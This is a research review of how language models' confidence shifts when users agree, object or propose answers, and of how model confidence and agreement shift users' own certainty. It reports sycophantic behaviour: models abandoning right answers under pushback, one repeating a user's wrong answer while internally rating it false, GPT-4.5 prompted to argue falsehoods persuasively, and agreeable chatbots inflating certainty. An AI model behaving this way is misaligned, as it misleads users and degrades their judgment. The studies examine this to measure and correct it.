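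An ordinary chat always shows the model's earlier answers, so both biases act at once. The next table covers the trials with a visible answer. It gives the model's final confidence in its first answer minus the ideal confidence, in percentage points.

| Model | Advice blanked out | Adviser agrees | Adviser disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +21 | +9 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +14 | +7 | +1 |
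| GPT-4o | +14 | +5 | −25 |

After a disagreement, Gemma 3 27B ended up close to the right confidence only because its bias toward its own answer and its overreaction to the adviser nearly cancelled out. GPT-4o's confidence ended up far too low. Overconfidence was smaller after agreement than with no advice because the ideal confidence was higher, which left less room to exceed it.

The adviser in these experiments was another model with a stated track record, which no real user has. It also gave no reasons for its advice. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may well differ in size in newer models.

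### Calibration after an objection

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks confidence in whatever answer the model currently gives, whereas Kumaran and colleagues tracked confidence in a single fixed answer. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the guessing games.) The paper's measure, ECE@T, is the ordinary ECE computed only from the answers at turn T, where a turn is one reply by the model. Computing the error separately for each turn keeps underconfidence early in a conversation from cancelling out overconfidence later.

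Researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B short factual questions and then challenged each answer, right or wrong, with a message drawn at random from eight kinds. Some expressed doubt ("Are you certain about that?"), one was an insult, one appealed to what most people think, and one proposed a different answer. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was higher for the second answers, given after the challenge, than for the first. It rose from 6.4% to 26.4% on the trivia set TriviaQA, from 7.3% to 21.6% on a set of science questions, and from 24.1% to 35.0% on questions that people had typed into Google.

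The model became overconfident because it gave up many right answers without losing a matching amount of confidence. This mismatch is more informative than the loss of accuracy itself, which the design made very likely. Most of the challenges offered no answer, and on the science questions, those that did always offered a wrong one.

Confidence sometimes rose after the challenge. In an average of 23.7% of the conversations where it rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. An objection can therefore leave a model more confident in a wrong answer than it was in the right one.

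Part of this probably comes from measuring confidence by token probability, which can rise when a model copies an answer the user has just typed, as it does when a model repeats itself. But only one of the eight kinds of message contained an answer to copy, so copying may not explain every case.

### How MTCal corrects the score

Zhang and colleagues also built a correction called MTCal, a small two-layer neural network that takes the language model's internal activations as input and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. MTCal doesn't change the language model.

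Ideally, one would train this network to minimise ECE@T directly. That isn't possible with standard methods, because sorting answers into bins involves jumps, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. MTCal uses a substitute:

1. Take all the training answers from one turn and sort them into bins by token probability.
2. Work out what share of the answers in each bin is right.
3. Train the network to output that share for every answer in the bin, by minimising the squared difference.

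For example, if second-turn answers with token probabilities around 85% are right only 45% of the time, the network learns to output about 45% for them. It can learn a different figure for first-turn answers with the same token probability. The table shows ECE for Llama 3.1 8B after one challenge. The middle column is for a version of MTCal that pools all turns into one set of bins.

| Question set | Token probability | Pooled version | MTCal |
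|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 26.4% | 21.3% | 2.3% |
| SciQ (science) | 21.6% | 16.3% | 6.4% |
| NQ (Google queries) | 35.0% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

Most of the gain on the first two sets comes from treating each turn separately. MTCal brought second-turn ECE below 10% for small Qwen and Gemma models, and it worked nearly as well on question sets it wasn't trained on.

The improvement looks smaller on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). This score also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones. Over all turns, Llama's Brier score fell from 0.222 to 0.200 on TriviaQA and from 0.313 to 0.228 on NQ. Always giving 50% confidence would score 0.25. MTCal's confidence scores are right on average at each turn, but they leave a lot of doubt about whether any single answer is right.

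One of the example conversations shows a rise in confidence that may be justified. Asked for the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, the model correctly answered Henry IV, and MTCal scored this answer 0.65. The user objected twice, but the model kept its answer, and the score rose to 0.69 and then 0.75. When the model finally switched to Henry of Grosmont, who was never king, the score dropped to 0.44. If answers the model keeps after an objection are more often right, a calibrated score should rise when the model keeps its answer.

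MTCal needs access to a model's internal activations, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT or Claude. Its score also doesn't change how confident the model's replies sound unless someone feeds the score back in. Zhang and colleagues did this with ConfChat, a method that uses the score to help choose the model's words. ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by 1.3 points on average and kept accuracy steadier when users challenged the model's answers.

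### Objecting versus supplying an answer

A message like "You're wrong, it's Hopper" both rejects the model's answer and supplies another. Most studies of pushback use messages that combine the two or, like Zhang and colleagues, mix different kinds at random. Tran tested the two separately, in the same experiments where four confidence readings moved in different directions after the model was asked to repeat an answer. Qwen2.5-7B got 119 of 200 trivia questions right and 81 wrong, and Tran then continued the same conversations with different second messages.

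| Second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 2 | 8 |
| Objection only | 12 | 71 |
| Right answer only | 57 | 10 |
| Objection and right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Wrong answer only | 1 | 77 |
| Objection and wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

(Most of the right answers "lost" after the user supplied the right answer are scoring errors.)

Tran concludes that the answer a user supplies, rather than the objection itself, influences the model. This holds for corrections, where naming the right answer fixed most errors with or without an objection, and objecting alone fixed few. Across the models and question sets that Tran kept, supplying the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as agreement or a request to repeat.

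But the conclusion understates the effect an objection can have. After a bare "I think that's wrong", the model gave up 71 of its 119 right answers, nearly as many as after a wrong suggestion. An objection that offers no alternative seems to make the model abandon its answer without pointing it to another, and if the model was right, most other answers are wrong.

Surprisingly, the model lost far fewer answers when the user's wrong answer came with an objection (30) than when it came alone (77). Open contradiction may prompt the model to defend its answer, but this is only a guess, because the messages also differed in wording.

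Tran also took the four confidence readings after each message. The table shows their average change from the first turn to the second, in percentage points, with the request to repeat as a baseline.

| Second message | Stated number | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to repeat | −10 | +14 | +15 | +1 |
| Agreement | −10 | +14 | +15 | 0 |
| Objection and right answer | −15 | +9 | +17 | 0 |
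| Objection and wrong answer | −17 | +2 | −3 | −26 |

The first two rows are almost identical. On all four readings, telling this model that it was correct changed its confidence no more than asking it to answer again did.

P(True) is the probability the model assigns to its current answer being true. In the bottom-row cases where the model replaced a right answer with the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by an average of 84.5 points. The model was repeating the user's answer while rating it as almost certainly false. This looks more like compliance than a change of mind, but a user who saw only the new answer couldn't tell which it was.

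In Tran's data, the change in calibration also depended on how confidence was measured. After an objection with a wrong answer, the ECE of token probability rose from 0.23 to 0.41, but that of stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, and that of P(True) barely moved. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on the same question set and found that ECE rose for all three. The two studies used different challenges, and the model in Tran's data started out stating confidence far below its accuracy, so there was less overconfidence to find. Stated confidence was still about 30 points too low after the objection, so the fall in its ECE isn't an improvement.

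This part of Tran's work is exploratory. Before running the study, Tran predicted that stated confidence would rise when a user argued for a wrong answer, but in Qwen2.5-7B it fell by 17 points. In Phi-4 it rose after all four messages in the table. All the models in the main comparison are small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

### Stated confidence as willingness to commit

If a model's stated confidence doesn't follow the evidence closely, it may instead measure how ready the model is to commit to its answer, as Kumaran (2026) proposes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. In the experiment, a model answers a question and states its confidence before being told that it must choose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know".

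Kumaran measured how well a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separates answers the model later commits to from those it withholds. On both measures, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format, stated confidence scored 0.16 higher on average for predicting commitment than for predicting correctness. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

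Noise alone may not explain this gap. Suppose stated confidence is a noisy estimate of being right, and the model withholds any answer that falls below a threshold. Confidence would then predict the decision to answer very well, because it determines that decision, but the noise would make it a weaker predictor of correctness. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that token probability could account for. If the remainder were only noise, it should predict neither outcome. In four models answering without step-by-step reasoning, it still predicted whether the model committed to an answer (a median score of 0.64) but not whether the answer was correct (0.49).

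The gap was just as large in four models that reason before answering, but token probability is a weaker measure for these models because their uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning. In Gemma 4, a probe on the activations just after the answer had a score of 0.94 for predicting the later decision, but only 0.66 for predicting whether the answer was correct.

This study suggests a way for a model's stated confidence to rise without new evidence. If a friendly reply makes the model more willing to stand by its answer, the model may state higher confidence even though the answer is no more likely to be right. No user tried to influence the model in the study, so it can't show that messages have this effect. Adding a message of agreement or objection between the study's two stages could test this.

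### How sure the user claims to be

In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025) varied how sure the user claimed to be. They added a suggested answer to each question and, in some versions, a statement that the user was about 20% or 80% sure of it. The models either answered difficult multiple-choice questions or read part of a conversation and forecast how it would turn out, for example whether a negotiation would end in a deal. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost when the suggestion was wrong.

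| Task and model | No certainty stated | "80% sure" | "20% sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 49.1 | 47.5 |
| Forecasting, Mistral 7B | 39.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| Forecasting, Mixtral 8x22B | 38.5 | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Forecasting, Qwen2 72B | 21.0 | 20.2 | 17.4 |
| Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 16.4 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| Questions, Mixtral 8x22B | 6.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| Questions, Gemma 2 9B | 19.7 | 20.3 | 17.5 |

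Sicilia and colleagues emphasise that most of the models discounted hedged suggestions, but the discount was less than 3 points in every row of the results table. When there are only two possible outcomes, a well-calibrated user who is 20% sure of one gives the other an 80% chance, so a model that believed her would lean away from her suggestion. Yet Llama 3.1 8B lost almost as much accuracy on forecasts when the user was 20% sure as when she was 80% sure.

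Other experiments also suggest that how confident or expert the user sounds makes little difference. In Tran's experiment, a hedged message that gave the right answer after "I think it's" was about as effective as blunter versions. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and that presenting the user as a beginner or an advanced student changed no model's rate by more than 4.4 percentage points.

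Yet Gemma 3 12B became much less likely to change its answer as its adviser's stated accuracy fell. A track record is better evidence than someone's own claim to be sure, so it makes sense to give it more weight. The models may also handle an explicit accuracy figure better than a remark about confidence.

Sicilia and colleagues then tried to repair the model's confidence by taking the user's message into account. The usual repair, Platt scaling, fits a straight line from a raw confidence signal Z, such as the logarithm of the answer's token probability, to the log-odds that the answer is right:

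log-odds(right) = αZ + β

Their method, SyRoUP, adds a separate adjustment to the slope and intercept for each kind of message u, which can be no suggestion, a suggestion without stated certainty, a hedged one or a confident one:

log-odds(right) = (α + γ_u)Z + (β + δ_u)

A token probability of 90% can imply a different chance of being right after a user's hedged suggestion than after a confident one. SyRoUP helps when the user's certainty is informative. On forecasts with calibrated users, it raised the share of variation in correctness explained by token probability from −0.6% to 5.0%. A negative share means the estimates were worse than always stating the average accuracy. When users' stated certainty was unrelated to their accuracy, the share rose only from −0.1% to 0.2%.

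Even 5% is low, so this improves a weak signal only slightly. Readers also can't easily tell from the model's explanations that it relied on the user's suggestion, because only 1.5% of the explanations the researchers examined mentioned it.

### Whether agreement raises confidence as much as objection lowers it

In these experiments, disagreement changed the model's confidence more than agreement did. Compared with advice whose content was blanked out, agreement raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence in its first answer by an average of 9 percentage points, and disagreement lowered it by 48. For GPT-4o the figures were 16 and 55. Part of this difference is legitimate, because confidence that is already high can fall further than it can rise. But the comparison with Bayes' rule accounts for that, and disagreement still had more than twice the effect it should have had, while agreement had about the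 right effect. In Tran's main model, agreement had no measurable effect beyond that of asking again.

In measurements, a user's objections lower a model's confidence in its first answer more than agreement raises it. If a user agreed and objected equally often, that confidence should tend to fall. This is evidence against one way confidence could build up, in which agreement raises the model's certainty and objections fail to bring it back down.

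The pattern looks different when we track the model's confidence in the user's belief instead of in its own first answer. When the two disagree on a question with two options, any confidence the model loses in its own answer goes to the user's. Suppose the driver believes her rattle comes from the heat shield. If the model first said it was probably a loose exhaust clamp, her objection is likely to move it a long way toward the heat shield. If the model had suggested the heat shield from the start, her agreement would have added little. Her message favours the heat shield in both cases, but it has the most effect when the model's disagreement could otherwise have made her less sure.

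Once the model has written "heat shield" in a reply, seeing that answer in the transcript as its own tends to make the model more confident in it. A model that is strongly swayed by the user and then becomes attached to its new answer would move toward the user's belief more easily than away from it, even though agreement itself has very little effect on its confidence.

It is unknown whether the second step happens. Kumaran and colleagues stopped after the model's second choice, and Zhang and colleagues ended each conversation as soon as the model changed its answer. Tran found that a model can repeat a user's answer while rating it as false. This gives some reason to doubt the second step, because an answer the model gave only to comply may not become harder to change. To test this, an experimenter would need to persuade a model to change its answer, continue for several neutral rounds,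 and then measure how much evidence it takes to change the answer back.

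## How the model's stated confidence changes the user's

A model's stated confidence can also change the user's. If a model calls a loose heat shield "almost certain" instead of "possible", the driver may become more confident that the shield is loose. Part of that increase is reasonable if the model is usually right.

Psychologists have found that two people who work together become more alike in confidence, and people's confidence seems to move toward an AI's in much the same way. This shift can happen without any change in their accuracy, and it can continue after the AI is no longer involved. Whether it harms a person's calibration depends on how confident and accurate they were beforehand. The AI usually has less influence when people promptly learn which answers were right.

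### How two people share confidence

This research grew out of the question of when two people make better decisions together than alone. *Joint perceptual decision-making* describes a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues in which two people at separate screens saw two displays, each showing six striped patches for 85 milliseconds. One patch in one display had slightly stronger contrast, and each person had to say which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports that the pairs did better than their better member did alone.

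Pairs seem to achieve this by telling each other how sure they are. *Does interaction matter?* points out that always taking the more confident answer can produce the same benefit even if the two people never interact.

The rule works only if the surer person is more likely to be right, which may not be the case when people use confidence scales differently. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good at the task, and each is right 90% of the time after a clear view and 60% of the time after a poor one. Ana states those numbers as her confidence, but Ben says 99% after a clear view and 92% after a poor one. If Ana saw the patches clearly and Ben didn't, the rule picks Ben's answer, because 92 is more than 90. If they used the same scale, the rule would pick Ana's.

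Partners move toward a common confidence scale, according to evidence reviewed in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026). Fusaroli and colleagues found that partners' language for expressing confidence converged, and that pairs with more similar language gained more accuracy. Bang and colleagues showed each person the other's confidence rating and automatically used the more confident answer as the pair's joint answer. Under this arrangement, partners' ratings were more alike than when they worked alone. Psychologists call this confidence matching. It is a form of confidence alignment, the drift of one party's average confidence toward the other's.

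Matching works best when partners are equally able. Suppose Ana is right 95% of the time after a clear view and 80% after a poor one, while Ben is right 70% and 50% of the time. If both use the same confidence ratings for clear and poor views, and the pair goes with the more confident answer, they will choose Ben's answer after a clear view over Ana's after a poor one, although hers is more likely to be right. Bang and colleagues found smaller gains in pairs of unequal ability. A person and an AI model often differ widely in ability on a given question, so matching may well do more harm between them than between two people.

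Matching can also raise a pair's average confidence. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that the less confident partner usually raises their confidence more than the other lowers theirs. For example, if one partner starts at 60% and the other at 90%, they might meet at 80% instead of the midpoint, 75%. This could help explain why pairs are often surer than individuals even when they are no more accurate.

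Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2013), in *Learning to Make Collective Decisions*, found such a rise in 29 pairs who did the patch task 256 times. Confidence increased progressively, and faster in pairs who talked than in pairs who only saw each other's ratings. Members of the two groups were individually equally good at the task, so skill can't explain the difference in confidence. Confidence rose even though everyone received feedback after each trial.

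Mahmoodi and colleagues compare this with an experiment in which two people took turns pressing on each other's finger. Each was told to return exactly the force they had just felt, yet the force escalated rapidly. It escalated much less when they pressed with a joystick. This is only an analogy, but it shows how two people can raise a level that each is trying to hold steady.

Personality also affects how much confidence rises. Trait confidence is a person's stable tendency to give high or low confidence ratings across many kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues formed 105 pairs from people who were high or low in this trait and gave them general knowledge questions. Confidence rose when people worked together, especially when both partners were high in the trait and they talked. Talking also produced the largest gains in accuracy, so part of the rise was probably justified. Partners' confidence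 converged quickly whether they talked or only saw each other's answers and ratings, but convergence predicted better accuracy only in the pairs who didn't talk. One earlier study suggests that pairs low in the trait gain the most confidence, but another suggests that pairs high in it do.

### Private belief and public report

People may state more confidence without feeling more confident. If a pair adopts whichever answer is stated more confidently, anyone with a confident partner has to sound confident too to have any influence.

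In *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, Friedemann, Bang and Yeung (2025) tried to separate what people believed from what they reported in two experiments, with 29 and 59 participants. Participants made quick visual judgments, such as which of two boxes held more dots, and stated their confidence. They then usually saw a partner's answer and confidence. They believed the partners were earlier participants, but a program generated them. One partner's confidence centred on 67% and the other's on 92%, although both were right about 80% of the time.

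On a third of the trials, participants could look at an easier version of the picture instead of seeing the partner's answer. Someone who is privately sure should decline this offer more often, so how often participants declined served as a measure of their private confidence. Everyone completed two sessions. In one, participants got no feedback and were paid for being accurate and well calibrated. In the other, they got feedback on every trial, and the more confident of the two answers became the joint answer.

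Participants stated more confidence with the bolder partner in both sessions. The difference was 4.5 and 5.7 points in the two experiments without feedback, and about 7.5 points in both experiments with joint decisions. In the sessions without feedback, participants were less than 5 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so their confidence depended about as much on their partner's boldness as on whether they were right.

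In the joint-decision session, participants' willingness to look again didn't follow their stated confidence, which suggests that they had changed only the confidence they reported. In the session without feedback, they tended to look again less often with the bolder partner, as they would if they felt surer. But this tendency was not statistically significant in either experiment (p = 0.09 and 0.10), so the evidence for a change in how sure they felt is only suggestive.

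Esmaily, Zabbah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*, did find signs of a change in belief, even though their task had both feedback and a joint decision. Their two small experiments, with 12 and 15 participants, again used computer-generated partners whom the participants took to be human. With a confident partner, participants answered faster and more confidently but no more accurately. With a hesitant partner, their pupils were larger between trials, which earlier research links to greater uncertainty. But pupils also widen with effort, surprise and arousal, so the disagreement between the two papers remains unresolved.

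A user in a chat usually makes the final decision herself and has no reason to exaggerate her confidence to outdo the model. If her stated confidence follows the model's, it is probably more likely to reflect what she believes than if she were competing with the model.

### An AI's confidence over 120 predictions

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people also match their confidence to an AI's. They asked 270 adults in the United States to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts about each person, such as age, education and occupation. The participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone, and rated their confidence in each one from 51% to 100%.

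The AI was a random forest, a statistical classifier that combines many decision trees. It used no language and showed only its prediction and its confidence as a percentage. In the second stage it was right on 32 of the 40 questions (80%) and its average confidence was 80.4%, so its confidence closely matched its overall accuracy. Participants working without its help were right about 64% of the time.

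In the second stage, participants still gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's, so any change in these ratings came from what the AI had shown on earlier questions. Li and colleagues measured the distance between each participant's average confidence and 80.4%. The table shows how much this distance shrank from the first stage, in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

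| Stage | All participants | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Alone again | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.18 (not significant) |

Participants were about equally accurate in all three stages, so greater skill doesn't explain the change in their confidence. The AI's role also made no detectable difference. The change occurred when the AI advised the participant, when the more confident of the two decided, and when the AI always decided and the participant only watched.

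Feedback weakened the effect, although Blanchard and colleagues report that it strengthened confidence matching in Bang and colleagues' human pairs. Li and colleagues explain that feedback pulls people's confidence toward their own accuracy, which here was 64%, and away from the AI's 80%.

However, every participant saw an AI with the same average confidence, and nobody completed the second stage without one. Most participants started below the AI's average of 80.4%, so anything that raised their confidence, such as practice, would have looked like alignment. Some participants who started above the AI became less confident, which Li and colleagues take as evidence against a general boost, but people with unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time anyway.

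The experiments with computer-generated partners partly fill this gap, because they compared a hesitant partner with a bold one and found the expected difference. But the participants thought their partners were people. People probably align their confidence with an AI's too, but the size of the effect in Li and colleagues' study is less certain than it appears in the table.

Participants who had the AI as an adviser could revise their answers after seeing its prediction. Their average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points on their first answers and by 3.0 points on their final ones. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer at least 60% of the time. This was partly sensible, because the AI was right more often than they were.

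The AI's confidence never responded to the participants. The experiment therefore bears on the path from model to user and cannot reveal a loop.

### When moving toward the AI improves calibration

If a person's confidence changes while her accuracy stays the same, her calibration changes too. Li and colleagues sort users into four kinds by whether the user is overconfident or underconfident and whether she is more or less confident than the AI. The examples in the table are invented, and the last column gives the number of participants of each kind in the second stage.

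| User | Example | Effect of moving toward 80% | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, less sure than the AI | Right 64%, says 72% | Worsens calibration | 201 |
| Overconfident, surer than the AI | Right 64%, says 90% | Improves it | 25 |
| Underconfident, less sure than the AI | Right 70%, says 60% | Improves it up to 70%, then worsens it | 44 |
| Underconfident, surer than the AI | Right 90%, says 85% | Worsens it | 0 |

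Three-quarters of the participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward its confidence widened the gap between their own confidence and accuracy. The AI's stated confidence of 80% roughly matched its own accuracy but was much higher than theirs. A well-calibrated AI can therefore make its users' calibration worse. If an AI expressed less confidence, more users would start out more confident than it, and the overconfident ones among them would benefit from lowering their confidence toward the AI's.

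Within the largest group, participants whose confidence was closer to the AI's had larger calibration errors (a correlation of −0.80 between distance and error, holding accuracy constant). This follows almost entirely from arithmetic, because if two people are equally accurate and both overconfident, the one whose confidence is nearer to the AI's 80% must have the larger gap. The evidence from before and after is weaker. The correlation between participants' accuracy and confidence fell from 0.17 in the first stage to 0.06 with the AI and 0.03 afterward, but drops of this size could easily be due to chance.

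Among participants advised by the AI, those with larger calibration errors were also more likely to stick with a wrong answer when the AI was right, and their final decisions were less accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that the AI's confidence made people surer of their own answers, and so less willing to take its advice. These are correlations across participants, so they don't prove that explanation.

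### Confidence from language models

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test with language models in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. Participants answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and gave their confidence in each answer. Some then saw a model's answer, others saw its answer and its stated confidence, and a control group saw neither. Everyone could revise their responses. The models were GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1, all now old.

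People working alone were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time, so they were overconfident by only about 4 points. Seeing a model's answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, whether or not the model's confidence was shown. But their overconfidence also rose, by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Since overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, their confidence must have risen by about 10 and 14 points, respectively.

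A good part of the rise was justified, and the rest was escalation after one message. Displaying the model's confidence significantly increased overconfidence without significantly improving accuracy. This is the clearest evidence here that a language model's stated confidence affects people beyond the effect of its answer.

Nearly all of the change came from people with below-median confidence in their first answer:

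| What they saw | Change in accuracy | Change in overconfidence | Implied change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | +8.6 | +7.0 | +15.6 |
| Answer and stated confidence | +11.9 | +14.1 | +26.0 |

People with above-median confidence hardly changed at all. This fits the upward asymmetry in human pairs, where hesitant people move most.

The models' stated confidence was also hard to interpret. When these models stated full confidence, they were right only about 80% to 86% of the time. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 25 points with each 10-point drop in stated confidence. An answer given with 90% confidence was therefore right only a little more than half the time, but most readers would find 90% reassuring. When a model's confidence was between 80% and 90%, seeing its answer made people more overconfident without making them more accurate.

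In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, longer explanations also made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (summarised in Koch, 2026, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*).

Koch also describes two studies by Fernandes and colleagues on how people judge their own performance after getting help from an AI. The studies had 246 and 452 participants, who worked on logic problems like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In the first study, people using a language model scored about 3 points above the norm for the test but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. People often overrate themselves without AI too, and the weakest performers usually do so most. With AI help, this pattern weakened or disappeared, so skilled users no longer judged themselves noticeably more accurately than unskilled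 ones.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no such overconfidence when 704 people predicted their own scores on a final six-item test. On average, people underestimated their scores by 0.93 items in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with ordinary AI access, though differences among the study's five conditions were not significant. Participants' confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well in every condition. Perhaps people overrate work they did with an AI but not what they can do later. The studies used different tasks, however, which could also explain the difference.

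### Learning an AI's errors

People can also absorb an AI's systematic errors. Glickman and Sharot studied this in experiments with 1,401 participants (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024). They measured bias in judgment rather than confidence, but in both cases an AI's earlier answers affect the judgments people make before seeing its next one.

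In the main experiment, 50 people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Half the groups were actually more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy, and choosing the more common answer more often improved its predictions.

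New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. Before they saw any of the network's answers, their own were evenly split. By the last block of trials with the network, 61% of their first answers were "more sad".

Other groups saw answers from people instead of the network, or received false information about whose answers they were seeing. The third column shows how often participants switched their answer when the other party disagreed. The last column shows how far their own "more sad" answers rose above their starting level, averaged over all the trials.

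| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched after disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 17% | 3.9 points |
| Humans | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| Humans | Human | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

People who saw human answers changed their own nearly three times as often when those answers were labeled as coming from an AI. Both the label and the actual source also affected how people's own judgments gradually changed. Part of the source's effect is unsurprising, since the human answers were only 55% "more sad" and so contained less bias to learn than the AI's.

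The influence can also be beneficial. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen moved to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points increased their own bias by about 2 points, while an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two influences were equally strong relative to their starting points, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had affected them more, which matters because people are unlikely to correct for an influence they don't notice.

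The "feedback loop" in the paper's title runs through training, from one group of people to an AI and then to another group. The AI didn't adjust to the people who saw its answers, so this loop differs from one in which a user and a model raise each other's confidence during a conversation.

### An assistant that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that when an AI keeps making mistakes, users stop listening to it only if they learn that it was wrong.

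Psychology students first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue as persuasively as it could for an assigned answer, using false information if necessary. Depending on the student, the assistant was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. It agreed with the student's original answer on two of those four and always disagreed on the fifth.

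The first two experiments used a fifth question on which the student had low confidence. With feedback after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded the student 95% of the time, compared with 61% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 90% and 89%.

In the experiment with feedback, students' average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21 to 76 on a scale where 0 is a pure guess and 100 is certainty. These ratings correspond to probabilities of about 60% and 88%. Their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Some of the rise in confidence probably comes from choosing questions with unusually low ratings, because a second rating would tend to be higher even without a conversation. But 88% was still too confident for students who were right about half the time on a question with two options.

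A third experiment, with 420 students, used a harder test. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the assistant, while others saw only one message stating that the wrong answer was correct. The table shows how many students adopted the wrong answer.

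| Feedback | Assistant's earlier record | Conversation | Single statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always right | 67% | 25% |
| Yes | Always wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No | Always right | 38% | 19% |
| No | Always wrong | 48% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record again made no significant difference. In the second experiment, students rated the assistant that was always wrong as making more errors than the one that was always right, but they were just as likely to follow it. Trust was high from the start of the conversations and fell only when feedback showed that the assistant had been wrong.

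Knowledge gave the students some protection against false arguments. On the first question of the first two experiments, where most students had strong opinions, the assistant changed their minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On questions where they had little confidence, it was about equally persuasive either way.

GPT-4.5 is no longer available, and ordinary assistants aren't instructed to defend false answers. So the experiment shows how people respond to a persistently wrong assistant, but not how often they meet one. An ordinary user is probably closer to the condition without feedback, though. The driver with the rattle, for example, won't learn whether the model was right until someone looks under the car.

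The single statement "The correct answer is X", which expresses complete certainty but gives no reasons, changed the minds of 17% of the students overall. Conversations changed the minds of 42%. An AI's certainty can change people's minds by itself, even when they start out sure of the right answer, but many more change their minds when the AI can argue its case and answer their objections.

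## How an agreeable model affects the user's certainty

A model can make a user more certain by agreeing with her, without expressing any confidence of its own. Suppose the driver has the rattle fixed and then tells a model that the garage overcharged her by $50. If the model replies that she has every right to be annoyed, she may feel more certain that she was overcharged, even though the reply contains no probability and no information about the bill.

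Agreement can make a user's opinion more extreme, more certain or less accurate, and studies often don't separate these effects. If the driver's estimate of the overcharge rises from $50 to $200, her opinion has become more extreme. If her estimate stays at $50 but she goes from 60% to 90% sure that the garage overcharged her at all, she has become more certain. Whether either change makes her less accurate depends on what the job should have cost. Many experiments on agreeable models can't measure accuracy because they use questions about politics or personal conflicts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) is an exception because it uses a rule-discovery task.

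People who talk to a model instructed to agree with them end up more certain than people who talk to one instructed to disagree. Compared with a neutral or ordinary model, a model instructed to agree has had little or no effect on certainty. Ordinary models also tend to agree with users, yet in one large experiment they brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

### Political opinions after a short chat

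Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, measured how extreme people's views were and how certain people were of them, before and after a short conversation with a chatbot. Hedrih (2026) describes the design of the study's three experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty about it, talked to GPT-4o, and then rated both again. Some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to affirm their view, and some to one instructed to question it. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats, to show how much ratings change when people simply give them twice. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and asked about abortion, immigration and healthcare.

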